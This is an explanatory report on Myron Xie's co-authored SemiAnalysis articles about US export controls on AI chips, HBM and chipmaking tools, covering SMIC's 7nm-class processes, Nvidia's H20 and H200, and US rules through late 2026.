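# Myron Xie's SemiAnalysis reporting on China's chipmaking tools and US export controls

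## Myron Xie's articles and the export controls they examine

Myron Xie is an analyst at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries and publishes a widely read newsletter. According to his SemiAnalysis staff page, he specialises in AI accelerators (the processors that train and run AI models) and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside them. He leads the firm's Accelerator & HBM Model, which forecasts demand for both. He holds degrees in commerce and law from Monash University in Australia.

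Between September 2023 and September 2025, Xie co-wrote five newsletter articles on US export controls, the rules that require a licence to sell certain chips, chipmaking tools and memory to China. All five bear on whether those rules limit China's ability to make or buy AI chips. Each has several authors, and the bylines do not show who did which part, so no finding can be attributed to Xie alone.

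### The five articles

- 12 September 2023: Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, subtitled "US Sanctions Have Failed", argued that the controls were failing, because SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had made an advanced phone chip for Huawei in spite of them. Dylan Patel, the first author of all five articles, founded SemiAnalysis.
- 24 October 2023: Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Wafer Wars*, judged the rules issued that month very strict on AI chips and much weaker on the tools that make them. The other authors were Daniel Nishball and Wega Chu.
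- 9 November 2023: Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, reported that Nvidia had three new chips, the H20, L20 and L2, that fitted just inside the new limits.
- 16 April 2025: Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, argued that a Huawei system of 384 linked chips could outperform Nvidia's best comparable system, at about four times the power, and that it depended on foreign parts. The SemiAnalysis archive lists five more authors: Patrick Zhou, Ivan Chiam, AJ Kourabi, Christopher Seifel and Doug O'Laughlin.
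- 8 September 2025: Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, concluded that a shortage of HBM would hold down Huawei's output of AI chips and that export controls "have been effective". Xie and Jeff Koch were the other two authors.

Over two years, Xie and his co-authors went from judging the controls a failure to judging them a success. This was partly a change of mind, since they described SMIC's yields (the share of its chips that work) as good in 2023 and poor in 2025. But the two verdicts also concern different stages of production, and controls can work at one stage and fail at another. In 2023 the authors were writing mostly about processors, and mentioned in passing that the US restricted no equipment for making HBM. By 2025 the US had restricted HBM itself, and memory was what Huawei lacked. Even then they called the sanctions on SMIC and on CXMT,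 China's main memory maker, "flimsy".

### How an AI chip is made

Engineers design an AI chip by arranging billions of transistors with specialised software, much of it from the US firms Cadence and Synopsys. Chip designers include Nvidia, the US company that leads the market, and Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that makes the rival Ascend line. The designer sends the plan to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. TSMC in Taiwan is the most advanced foundry, and SMIC is the largest in China. Huawei has used both and is building its own factories.

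The foundry builds up the circuit in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, a machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine then shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, and the light alters the film where it lands. A chemical bath washes part of the film away. An etching tool cuts into the material that the film no longer covers, and deposition tools add new coats of metal or insulator. In September 2023, Xie and his co-authors wrote that SMIC's 7nm process needs more than 60 layers of lithography, about 40 of them critical.

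The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography. Two US companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research, and Japan's Tokyo Electron sell much of the etching and deposition equipment. KLA, also a US company, specialises in inspection. All five companies sell to China.

The "7nm" in a process's name refers to its node, or manufacturing generation. A 7nm process packs transistors more tightly than a 14nm one, but no part of the chip has to measure seven nanometres.

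The wavelength of a machine's light largely determines how fine a pattern it can print. The most advanced machines of the older type, deep ultraviolet (DUV), use light of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and China cannot buy them. A chipmaker that has only DUV can still print finer patterns by multipatterning, which splits one dense layer into two or more sparser patterns and prints them in turn, so that the lines of one fall between the lines of another. Xie and his co-authors pointed out in *Wafer Wars* that TSMC and Intel reached 7nm this way.

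Multipatterning takes more time because every extra pass occupies a machine. Each pattern must also line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, an accuracy that engineers call overlay. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm, cited a newspaper report that SMIC's dependence on multipatterning for its newest process probably lowers both yield and efficiency.

Yield matters because a foundry pays for the whole wafer whether or not the chips on it work. Each wafer holds many dies, the rectangles of silicon that become chips. If it holds 80 and only 40 work, the yield is 50% and each working die costs twice what it would if all 80 worked. Defects reduce yield most when dies are large, since a single defect can ruin an entire die, and AI processors have some of the largest dies in the industry.

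After the foundry finishes the wafer, a machine cuts it into dies and a packaging firm mounts each compute die on a base with several stacks of HBM around it. Each stack consists of memory dies joined by vertical connections through the silicon. The processor needs this arrangement because it must repeatedly fetch the billions of numbers that make up a large AI model, and with slower memory it would spend much of its time waiting for them. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the US make nearly all the world's HBM. CXMT had shipped little HBM by September 2025, according to Xie and his co-authors.

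An AI chip needs both a compute die and HBM, so whichever is scarcer limits the number of finished chips. The US government therefore does not have to block every input if it can block one of them well.

### The US rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It issued the first major round on 7 October 2022. The stated aim was to limit China's ability to "obtain advanced computing chips" and to develop AI and supercomputers. The government's concerns included the use of these technologies for military planning, the design of nuclear and other weapons, and mass surveillance. The rules stopped Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 processors to China and restricted tools for making advanced processors and memory there. Nvidia soon began selling substitutes, the A800 and H800, which kept the computing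 power of the originals and reduced only the speed of the links between chips.

BIS announced the second round on 17 October 2023 to close the gap that Nvidia had used. Fierce Electronics, a trade publication, reported that this round covered the A800 and H800 too. BIS also added chipmaking tools to its list, mostly to match controls that Japan and the Netherlands had introduced earlier that year.

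In the third round, on 2 December 2024, BIS announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold as a separate product, with full compliance due by 31 December. Chinese companies could then no longer import the HBM stacks that their own processors need. Xie and his co-authors are inconsistent about which generations the rule covers. In April 2025 they treated HBM2E, an older generation, as banned, but in September 2025 they wrote that the rule covers anything more advanced than HBM2E.

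By mid-December 2025, President Trump had loosened US policy by approving sales of Nvidia's H200 to China with a 25% surcharge, according to TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025). The H200 has nine times the processing power that the control thresholds permit, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. It also contains a type of HBM that the US still bans from export to China as a separate product. All five articles predate Trump's decision, so their forecasts assume stricter controls on Nvidia's chips than China later faced.

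### How to weigh the articles

The most reliable material in the articles comes from company filings and earnings calls. For example, Xie and his co-authors wrote in October 2023 that Lam Research's revenue from China had risen 102% in a quarter, to $1,671 million. They took these figures from the company's results, which anyone can check.

Xie and his co-authors also take much of their information from people they do not name. In the September 2023 article, they wrote "We hear" before their count of SMIC's lithography machines and "Rumors state" before the size of its next factory. For SMIC's defect rate, they had only "a few soft remarks from our sources in China". They conceded that hearsay was not enough and looked for support in published images of the chip and in users' tests, which showed little variation between phones.

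They became less cautious about Huawei's links to TSMC during 2025, though their sources remained unnamed. In April they passed on a rumour that Huawei was still getting wafers from TSMC through another company, and added that they could not verify it. By September they believed that TSMC was making Huawei's network switches and datacentre processors, and wrote of "ample evidence" that Chinese buyers were still using shell companies at TSMC.

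The production forecasts come from SemiAnalysis's own models. For the model Xie leads, SemiAnalysis says its analysts calculate shipments from equipment requirements, wafer starts and packaging orders. This method is sensible because each figure limits the others. A forecast cannot contain more chips than the supply of wafers and memory stacks allows. But the firm sells the model and does not publish all of its inputs. Outsiders can redo the arithmetic with the published totals, but it is much harder for them to test the assumptions about yield or about how much of its capacity SMIC gives to Huawei. The figure of 805,000 Ascend chips for 2025 is an estimate, and it is less certain than its precision suggests.

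SemiAnalysis also keeps part of each article for paying subscribers. In the November 2023 article, that part is nearly everything after the introduction, including the discussion of Huawei's competing chip. In the CloudMatrix article, it includes the detailed power budget.

Under SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Policies*, a qualified supervisory analyst reviews the firm's research for institutional investors before publication but does not review the newsletter, and some errors get through. *Wafer Wars*, for example, describes anisotropic etching as sideways and isotropic etching as vertical. In normal usage, anisotropic etching cuts in one direction, usually straight down, and isotropic etching cuts in all directions. The mistake doesn't affect the article's main point, that BIS had widened the controls to cover both, but it is a basic one for an article about chipmaking tools.

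The buyers of Xie's model include large cloud companies, chip companies and investors. A SemiAnalysis recruitment page adds to this list many of the world's largest hedge funds, and government agencies. The firm also sells stock-market investors a service that its *Core Research* page describes as a denser version of the newsletter, with export controls among its subjects. Customers who stake money on shipment forecasts give the firm a strong reason to get volumes right, but less reason to be careful about whether a policy has "failed", because quarterly results cannot settle that. The firm's compliance policy does restrict staff from trading in hundreds of chip and AI securities.

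Xie and his co-authors also have policy preferences. In September 2023 they listed twenty further restrictions that the US and its allies could impose, though they said they were not advocating any in particular. By September 2025 they were calling for a ban on all HBM shipments to China and for the Trump administration to put CXMT on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American technology.

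SemiAnalysis has since moved closer to the investment business. In mid-2026 Tema ETFs (2026), a US fund manager, announced a partnership with the firm to launch semiconductor funds. TechNews' *先唱衰 CPO 再推 ETF 撈底？* (2026), a report from Taiwan, described accusations that SemiAnalysis was acting as both player and referee, because it had predicted delays to a new optical technology early that June, shares in the sector fell, and it then joined Tema in launching a fund for optical companies at the end of the month. In late July, according to Tema ETFs' *China Memory Giant CXMT Becomes a Top Holding in Tema Memory ETF* (2026), another fund launched with SemiAnalysis put 10.56% of its portfolio into CXMT, the company that Xie and his co-authors had wanted on the Entity List ten months earlier. These deals came too late to be evidence of bias in the five articles, but they matter for anyone who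 uses the firm's newer work on Chinese memory.

Several related SemiAnalysis pieces do not carry Xie's name. In the most important, *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) described how Huawei buys chipmaking tools through affiliates that are not on the Entity List. They judged the existing controls effective but in need of updates and stronger enforcement. The piece appeared in October 2024, before the HBM rule, so the firm's view had begun to shift before memory became the issue. Xie and his co-authors later took from it the estimate that Huawei's factory network spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, so part of their article's case rests on research for which Xie is not credited.

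Press reports that repeat SemiAnalysis's claims add little evidence for them. Fierce Electronics, for example, took its account of the H20 from SemiAnalysis. Agreement from researchers who do their own analysis is stronger evidence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, agrees with SemiAnalysis's main claim of September 2025 that HBM is the key bottleneck in Huawei's production.

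## What the October 2023 rules banned and the chips Nvidia built to fit them

### The 2022 test and the A800 and H800

Under the October 2022 rules, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met two thresholds. Its computing power, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800, and its links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Fast links matter because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

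A chip that stayed under either limit was legal, so Nvidia slowed only the links in the A800 and H800. The H100 scores about 15,800 on the computing measure, more than three times the limit, and the H800 could match that score. Xie and his co-authors wrote in *Wafer Wars* that the A800 and H800 performed almost identically to the originals in real AI work, and that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China.

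### The October 2023 limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the chip half of its second round of controls as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule dropped the link-speed test and renamed the computing measure total processing performance (TPP). It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres.

The law firm Hughes Hubbard explained in *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* that the density limit stops buyers from ordering more of a smaller chip instead. For example, a chip with a TPP of 4,000 on a 400 mm² die falls under the 4,800 limit, but two of them together offer 8,000. The chip's density of 10 is enough to restrict it.

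The rule sorts chips into two groups. The limits for the upper group come from Mondaq, which republishes law firms' briefings, and those for the lower group come from Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication. A chip needs a licence if it fits any row.

| Group in the rule | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
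| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

*Wafer Wars* reduces this to a density of 5.92 for "an absolute ban" and 3.2 for a licence, with a mention of further tiers. Strictly, chips in both groups can be exported with a licence, though BIS will usually refuse one for the more powerful chips. *Wafer Wars* also leaves out the row that starts at 2,400, which shaped Nvidia's next product.

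The new limits covered far more than the A800 and H800. Xie and his co-authors listed Intel's Gaudi 2 and Gaudi 3 and AMD's MI250X and MI300 among the blocked chips. They were surprised that Nvidia's small L4 was blocked too, since even people who favour strict controls had not asked for that. They expected BIS to license the RTX 4090, a gaming card, because Nvidia does not design it for datacentres. BIS exempted certain high-end gaming chips altogether, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

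### The prediction and the H20

On 24 October 2023, Xie and his co-authors wrote that Nvidia could not design another chip for China, even from scratch. They thought the density limit would push Nvidia back to something like its 2017 V100, and that padding a die with blank silicon would not help because BIS had accounted for that. They concluded that no chip that met the rules could run large language models efficiently.

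Sixteen days later they reported that, "to our surprise", Nvidia had three chips that met the rules, the H20, L20 and L2, and already had product samples. They expected mass production within a month, which was too early, at least for the H20. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) put that chip's mass production in the second quarter of 2024.

The H20 is the most powerful of the three, and anyone can check it against the rule. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 296 trillion 8-bit ones. Either way the TPP is the same:

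148 × 16 = 296 × 8 = 2,368

This is 32 points below 2,400. The H20 uses the same large die as the H100, which measures 814 mm² according to the hardware database TechPowerUp, so the density is:

2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

TweakTown gives the same density for the H20 and 19.4 for the H100. The H20 therefore falls outside every row of the table. The TPP limit left Nvidia less room than the density limit. On an 814 mm² die, the density limit of 3.2 would have allowed a TPP of about 2,600. But any chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more also has to keep its density under 1.6, which would take a die of more than 1,500 mm².

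Xie and his co-authors had been roughly right about computing power. The V100 performed up to 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the H20 is less than a fifth faster. But they overlooked the memory. Neither TPP nor performance density includes memory, and Nvidia equipped the H20 with 96 gigabytes (GB) of HBM that delivers 4.0 terabytes per second (TB/s), more than four times the V100's rate.

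### Why a slower chip can run language models faster

Xie and his co-authors wrote that the H20 was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models, although the H100 can do 6.7 times as many operations per second. A rough calculation shows how both can be true.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the whole model from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 GB. The H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read it. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* implies a memory speed of about 3.36 TB/s for the H100, which would therefore need 20.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes the H20 less than half a millisecond, so its weak processor hardly matters and it generates tokens about 19% faster than the H100. After loading the model, the H20 also has 26 GB left for users' conversations,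 compared with about 10 GB on the H100.

The H20's advantage shrinks as a company serves more users at once. The chip can read the model once for a whole batch of users, but it must do the arithmetic for each of them. In this example the H20 falls behind the H100 at about 45 users. In practice this happens somewhat later, because each conversation adds its own data to read. The H20 is also far slower at processing long prompts and at the main stage of training, where arithmetic takes most of the time.

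### Whether the H20 circumvented the rule

The headline of the November 2023 article says that Nvidia's chips "circumvent" US restrictions. Nvidia can fairly reply that BIS published exact limits, and that a company that builds a chip below them is complying with the rule. BIS said it lowered the limits to cover chips that fell under the 2022 limits but were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", according to Export Compliance Daily. By that standard the rule worked quite well, since it left Nvidia's Chinese customers with chips that had about 85% less computing power than the H100.

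The better criticism is that BIS's rule covered arithmetic but not memory, which often determines how fast a model runs. The line between training and running models has also blurred since then. In September 2025, Xie and his co-authors pointed out that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, had become a main source of progress. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into running the model, which the H20 does well. BIS later included a limit on memory speed in its policy for the H200.

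### The limits on chipmaking tools

Xie and his co-authors thought much less of the other half of the October 2023 rules, which covered chipmaking tools. The largest change concerned the overlay, or alignment accuracy, of DUV lithography machines. The Netherlands already restricted machines with an overlay below 1.5 nanometres, which stopped ASML from freely selling its 2000i and later models to China. BIS raised the limit to 2.4 nanometres, which also restricted the older 1980i, a machine that TSMC, Intel and SMIC had used to make 7nm chips.

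ASML is Dutch, so the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needed a legal basis for controlling its exports. US rules normally apply to a foreign machine sent to China only if American parts and technology make up more than 25% of its value. For machines in the new overlay range, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) cut that threshold to zero, so any US content brings them under US rules. Xie and his co-authors estimated that ASML would need many years to redesign the 1980i without American technology.

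BIS then narrowed the rule so that a 1980i needs a licence only if the buyer's factory will use it to develop or make "advanced-node" chips, meaning logic chips of about 16nm and below and the denser kinds of memory. Xie and his co-authors called this a loophole because a company could equip a factory for older chips and convert it later, or move machines between sites. They read the rule as still letting SMIC receive the 1980i everywhere except at SN1 and SN2, the two plants where it made 7nm chips.

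ASML's own account supports them on the scale of the rule's effect. Its managers told investors that the rule would affect "a handful of fabs" and 10–15% of its shipments to China. China provided 46% of ASML's revenue at the time, so the company stood to lose 5–7% of its total revenue.

In BIS's public consultation, a commenter had already warned that Chinese foundries might resell whole production lines to military manufacturers. BIS replied that such transfers needed its permission, and that toolmakers usually keep staff on site who help to run the machines. Those staff are a safeguard only as long as the factory needs them, and Xie and his co-authors expected Chinese firms to be able to service the machines themselves within two years. In September 2025 they reported that the 1980 series was still entering China, and even going to some SMIC sites.

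### What the US should sell

By then the US government had banned the H20 and then indicated that it would license the chip after all. Press reports also described a possible new Nvidia chip for China, the B30A, based on the newer Blackwell generation. Xie and his co-authors thought it could have over ten times the H20's computing power. They expected it to offer half the performance of Nvidia's top chip, the B300, at half the price, so a Chinese buyer could match a B300 by buying two.

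They did not want to stop all sales. They thought the US should allow a better chip only once China could make a rival to the H20E (an H20 with more memory) "in significant volumes". They argued that Huawei would soon run short of HBM, so American chips would help Chinese AI companies through the shortage without slowing the effort to replace Nvidia. They noted that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the US controls.

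Xie and his co-authors were more relaxed about Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips in other countries' datacentres. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was renting Blackwell chips from Oracle and Google. They accepted that companies can train advanced models this way. But inspectors can check a datacentre in Malaysia more easily than one in China, and the US can cut off access to a rented chip but not to one that a company in China owns.

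Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued for selling more to China, saying in April 2026 that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The argument doesn't depend on Huang's obvious commercial interest. If Chinese developers build on Nvidia's chips and software, Huawei has fewer customers to fund its next chip and fewer programmers to improve its software. Companies had raised a similar worry in the 2023 consultation, where a member of Congress passed on a warning that Chinese products would replace American ones. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, also made a diplomatic argument, saying that the US had to resume Nvidia's sales to get China to restart exports of rare earth minerals.

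Much of the disagreement is about what happens when Nvidia doesn't sell China a chip. If Huawei can make a substitute, the US loses the sale and China has nearly as much computing power as before. If a memory shortage prevents Huawei from making one, China has less computing power. Xie and his co-authors' policy depends on there being such a shortage, and so on their forecast of Huawei's memory supply.

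They also thought Beijing, which was pressing Chinese technology companies not to buy the H20, would drop this policy as soon as Huawei ran out of HBM, or that it might be bluffing to get a better chip. The US then offered a better chip, but Beijing still limited imports.

### US decisions up to December 2026

President Trump's approval of the H200 became policy on 15 January 2026. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse a licence for such chips with case-by-case review. It applies to chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory speed under 6,500 GB/s. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, which is 6.7 times the H20's, and a memory speed of about 4,800 GB/s.

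The January rule limits total shipments of a chip to China to half of what the seller has shipped to US customers. Exports must not delay American orders, and an independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The US collects its 25% surcharge as a tariff by routing the chips through its own territory, according to Technopolis News.

This was too early by the test Xie and his co-authors had set. Only four months earlier, they had forecast that Huawei would make fewer AI chips in 2026 than in 2025.

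H200 sales started slowly. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

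Beijing was part of the reason. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that US licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the Chinese mainland. The January rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' sites in other countries. Hong Kong and Macau are the obvious places that could satisfy both governments.

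On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of them to China in the quarter to 25 October but had left them out of its forecast. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she did not explain why Nvidia had stopped or say whether the halt was permanent. The January rule still stands, so the halt came from Nvidia and not from a new US ban.

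Blackwell chips of the B30A's class still exceed the January limits. Ten times the H20's TPP is 23,680, above the 21,000 limit, so BIS would still presume refusal. The rule also covers only chips already on sale in the US when it appeared, which would exclude a version made for China.

Days before Nvidia's announcement, the US had also moved to restrict renting chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using foreign datacentres to get around the limits on shipping chips. Unusually, BIS credited the writing to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

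The rule took effect on 19 November. A seller now needs a licence to sell advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a datacentre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, counted across linked sites. That is about 760 H200s, a small number for a company that trains large models.

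Datacentres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. It makes an exception for qualifying American companies.

Xie and his co-authors had tolerated Chinese companies renting chips because the US could stop them, and BIS has now claimed the power to do so. How much access those companies lose will depend on how many licences BIS grants and on whether datacentre owners find out who their customers really are.

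## How SMIC makes 7nm-class chips and where its tools come from

### The case that sanctions had failed

The Kirin 9000S is a phone processor that SMIC made for Huawei on N+2, its second-generation 7nm-class process. In September 2023, Xie and his co-authors used the chip as their main evidence that US export controls had failed. SMIC had no EUV machines, yet the chip roughly matched Qualcomm's phone processors from one or two years earlier.

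Their best comparison used the A510, a small processor core that Huawei and Qualcomm both licensed from the British firm Arm. The core appears in Huawei's Kirin 9000S, which SMIC made, and in a 2022 Qualcomm chip that Samsung made on a newer process. The two versions had about the same speed and power use. This is a fairly direct test of the factories, but it makes SMIC look better than it should because Samsung's process had problems.

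Xie and his co-authors thought the controls had failed partly because most of the machines that deposit, etch, clean and inspect material on a 7nm wafer can also make 28nm chips, which the US does not try to stop China from making. They wrote that SMIC was telling suppliers it needed tools for 28nm and then using them for 7nm, but they named no source. They also blamed weak enforcement. The US had kept licensing sales to SMIC after its first 7nm-class process, N+1, crossed the legal limits, and they thought official checks on how buyers used the tools had failed. The lithography rules still allowed ASML's 1980i, which TSMC had used to make more than 100,000 7nm wafers per month.

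Their list of twenty possible restrictions covered nearly every stage of production. It included immersion lithography machines, the most advanced DUV type, which hold water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. It also included servicing, photoresist (the light-sensitive film), masks, etching gases, design software and the subsystems inside chipmaking tools. Limits on servicing and materials would affect machines China already owns, unlike a ban on new sales. Limits on subsystems would also affect Chinese toolmakers that rely on foreign parts. In September 2025 Xie and his co-authors welcomed the Trump administration's interest in controlling subsystems, but warned that suppliers in countries without such controls, such as Switzerland's VAT Group, could keep shipping them.

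### How many wafers SMIC can make

Lithography limits a chip factory's output because each wafer has to go back to the machines dozens of times. In 2023, Xie and his co-authors had heard that SMIC's first 7nm factory would have 15 immersion machines by the middle of 2024. ASML said its latest model could expose 330 wafers an hour. They halved this to 165 to allow for older models and longer exposures, and assumed that all 60 layers needed these machines. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so the sum is:

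15 × 165 × 720 ÷ 60 = 29,700 wafers per month

This matches their estimate of 30,000, but it assumes that every machine runs without downtime. If the machines work 80% of the time, the result falls to about 23,800. The calculation also counts too many layers, which makes the result too low, since only about 40 are critical and older machines can print some of the rest. With 40 layers and 80% working time, the factory could make about 35,600 wafers per month. The estimate of 30,000 is therefore reasonable for lithography alone, though a shortage of any other tool would lower it.

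In October 2023, Xie and his co-authors put N+2 capacity at nearly 20,000 wafers per month. In September 2025, they estimated that all of SMIC's production at 7nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers per month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The three articles are consistent, but their agreement is weak confirmation because they come from the same firm.

Xie and his co-authors also calculated that 30,000 wafers per month, at a 50% yield, would produce over 10 million dies the size of Nvidia's H100 each year. The arithmetic is right, since about 63 such dies fit on a wafer. But they later estimated that Huawei shipped only 805,000 AI chips in 2025, when memory was scarce and SMIC gave most of its advanced capacity to other products.

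### Why SMIC's yield was "good" in 2023 and "poor" in 2025

The figure behind the 2023 verdict was a rumoured 0.14 defects per square centimetre, about twice the rate that Xie and his co-authors gave for TSMC's N5 and N6 processes. A simple model, named after the mathematician Poisson, shows what this means for different chips. It assumes that defects fall at random and that a single one ruins a die:

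yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit area)

The table applies the model to two illustrative die sizes (107 mm² for a phone chip and 665 mm² for an AI chip) and to two actual chips.

| Die | Yield at 0.14 defects per cm² (SMIC) | Yield at 0.07 (TSMC) |
|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 107 mm² | 86% | 93% |
| Huawei's Kirin 9030, about 140 mm² | 82% | 91% |
| AI die, 665 mm² | 39% | 63% |
| Nvidia's H100, 814 mm² | 32% | 57% |

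The same defect rate at SMIC would leave it nearly level with TSMC on phone chips but far behind on AI chips. The 2023 article was mainly about a phone chip and the 2025 article was about Huawei's Ascend AI chips, so both could be right.

In September 2025 Xie and his co-authors blamed the low yields on the immaturity of SMIC's process and on export controls, as well as on die size. Two years earlier they had called N+2 healthy and expected SMIC to be able to make large AI dies by about 2025. SMIC did make them, but yields were low enough that phone processors were a better use of most wafers.

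The model leaves out two other important factors. Designers can often salvage a damaged AI die by switching off the faulty part, which raises the yield. But some dies without defects run too slowly or use too much power to sell. In 2023, Xie and his co-authors considered these losses the more important unknown. They were probably right to reject the claim that only 10% of SMIC's chips worked, because a 10% yield on a 107 mm² die would require about 2.2 defects per square centimetre, 15 times the rate they had heard.

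### The forecast of a "true 5nm" chip

In the same 2023 article, Xie and his co-authors forecast that SMIC and Huawei would have "a true 5nm based chip in 2025 or 2026". They thought DUV machines could produce over 130 million transistors per square millimetre with high yields. Without EUV, lithography would cost 55–60% more, but it makes up only about 30% of the cost of a 5nm process, so the total would rise by 17–18%. They rounded this to 20% and added that lower yields would push the real figure higher.

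Huawei's next major phone processor, the Kirin 9030, appeared in the Mate 80 series in late 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the chip's manufacturing process as N+3, a refinement of SMIC's 7nm technology that is "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC or Samsung.

SemiAnalysis took the chip apart at its new laboratory. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reported 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, an improved 7nm process. The byline also credits the laboratory's team and "4 others" but does not name Xie, though Afzal Ahmad was one of Xie's co-authors on the 2023 forecast.

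N+3's density is about 13% below the forecast. SemiAnalysis is setting up its laboratory to compete with TechInsights, and both firms agree that N+3 is a 7nm-class process.

SMIC got this far by taking multipatterning further than TSMC did for N6. For the finest features, it appears to print a row of lines, coat their sides with a thin film and then remove the lines, which leaves two walls of film for each original line. Repeating the process turns two walls into four. The transistors' fins (thin ridges of silicon that carry the current) are 32 nanometres apart, from which Ahmad and Wagner inferred that SMIC prints the original lines 128 nanometres apart. It uses the same method for the lowest layer of wiring, where the lines are 32.5 nanometres apart. SMIC also made the standard blocks of circuitry about 9.5% shorter than in N+2 and narrowed the spacing of the transistor gates by the same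 proportion, so a given circuit can fit into about 18% less area.

Ahmad and Wagner found that the extra steps add cost and make alignment harder, but the free part of their article doesn't give a cost per wafer, so it can't be used to check the 20% estimate. The chip is roughly level with Android flagships from three years earlier. Its fastest core uses 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more work on 1 watt. Huawei's core design accounts for some of that difference, and SMIC's manufacturing accounts for the rest.

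The 2023 forecast applied only if "nothing changes with current restrictions". Five weeks later, BIS restricted the 1980i at advanced factories, and it tightened the controls again in December 2024. The controls may therefore partly explain the shortfall in density. But the 1980 series continued to reach China, so SMIC may simply have found 5nm harder than Xie and his co-authors expected.

Ahmad and Wagner estimated that a further process, N+4, could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5nm. In June 2026 N+4 was still a theoretical design. They thought each change it required was plausible, but that making all the changes together would be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3.

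TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that N+3, the newest process, works for phones but would have low yields on the much larger dies that datacentre AI chips need. This casts doubt on the other half of the 2023 forecast, that large AI chips would soon follow the first 5nm phone chip.

### Foreign tools and rush orders

China was buying so many foreign tools that it provided nearly half the revenue of both ASML and Lam Research in the third quarter of 2023. Xie and his co-authors estimated that if Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron had similar shares, the four companies' sales to China would reach $8.7 billion for the quarter, 50% above the previous record.

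Xie and his co-authors attributed much of this to rush orders before new controls. ASML's managers said that other customers had postponed deliveries, which let the company fill Chinese orders for tools to make older kinds of chips. Xie and his co-authors called this explanation "convenient to say the least", noting that spending on tools in China and elsewhere usually rises and falls together, but this time only China's had recovered. The two explanations could both be true, since a company that fears a ban would take a delivery slot that another customer had given up.

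ASML's managers also told investors that Chinese demand would not peak in 2023 or 2024. According to TrendForce, China's share of the company's sales fell eight percentage points in a year, to 19% in the first quarter of 2026. The drop is consistent with earlier stockpiling, but sales growth elsewhere could also explain it.

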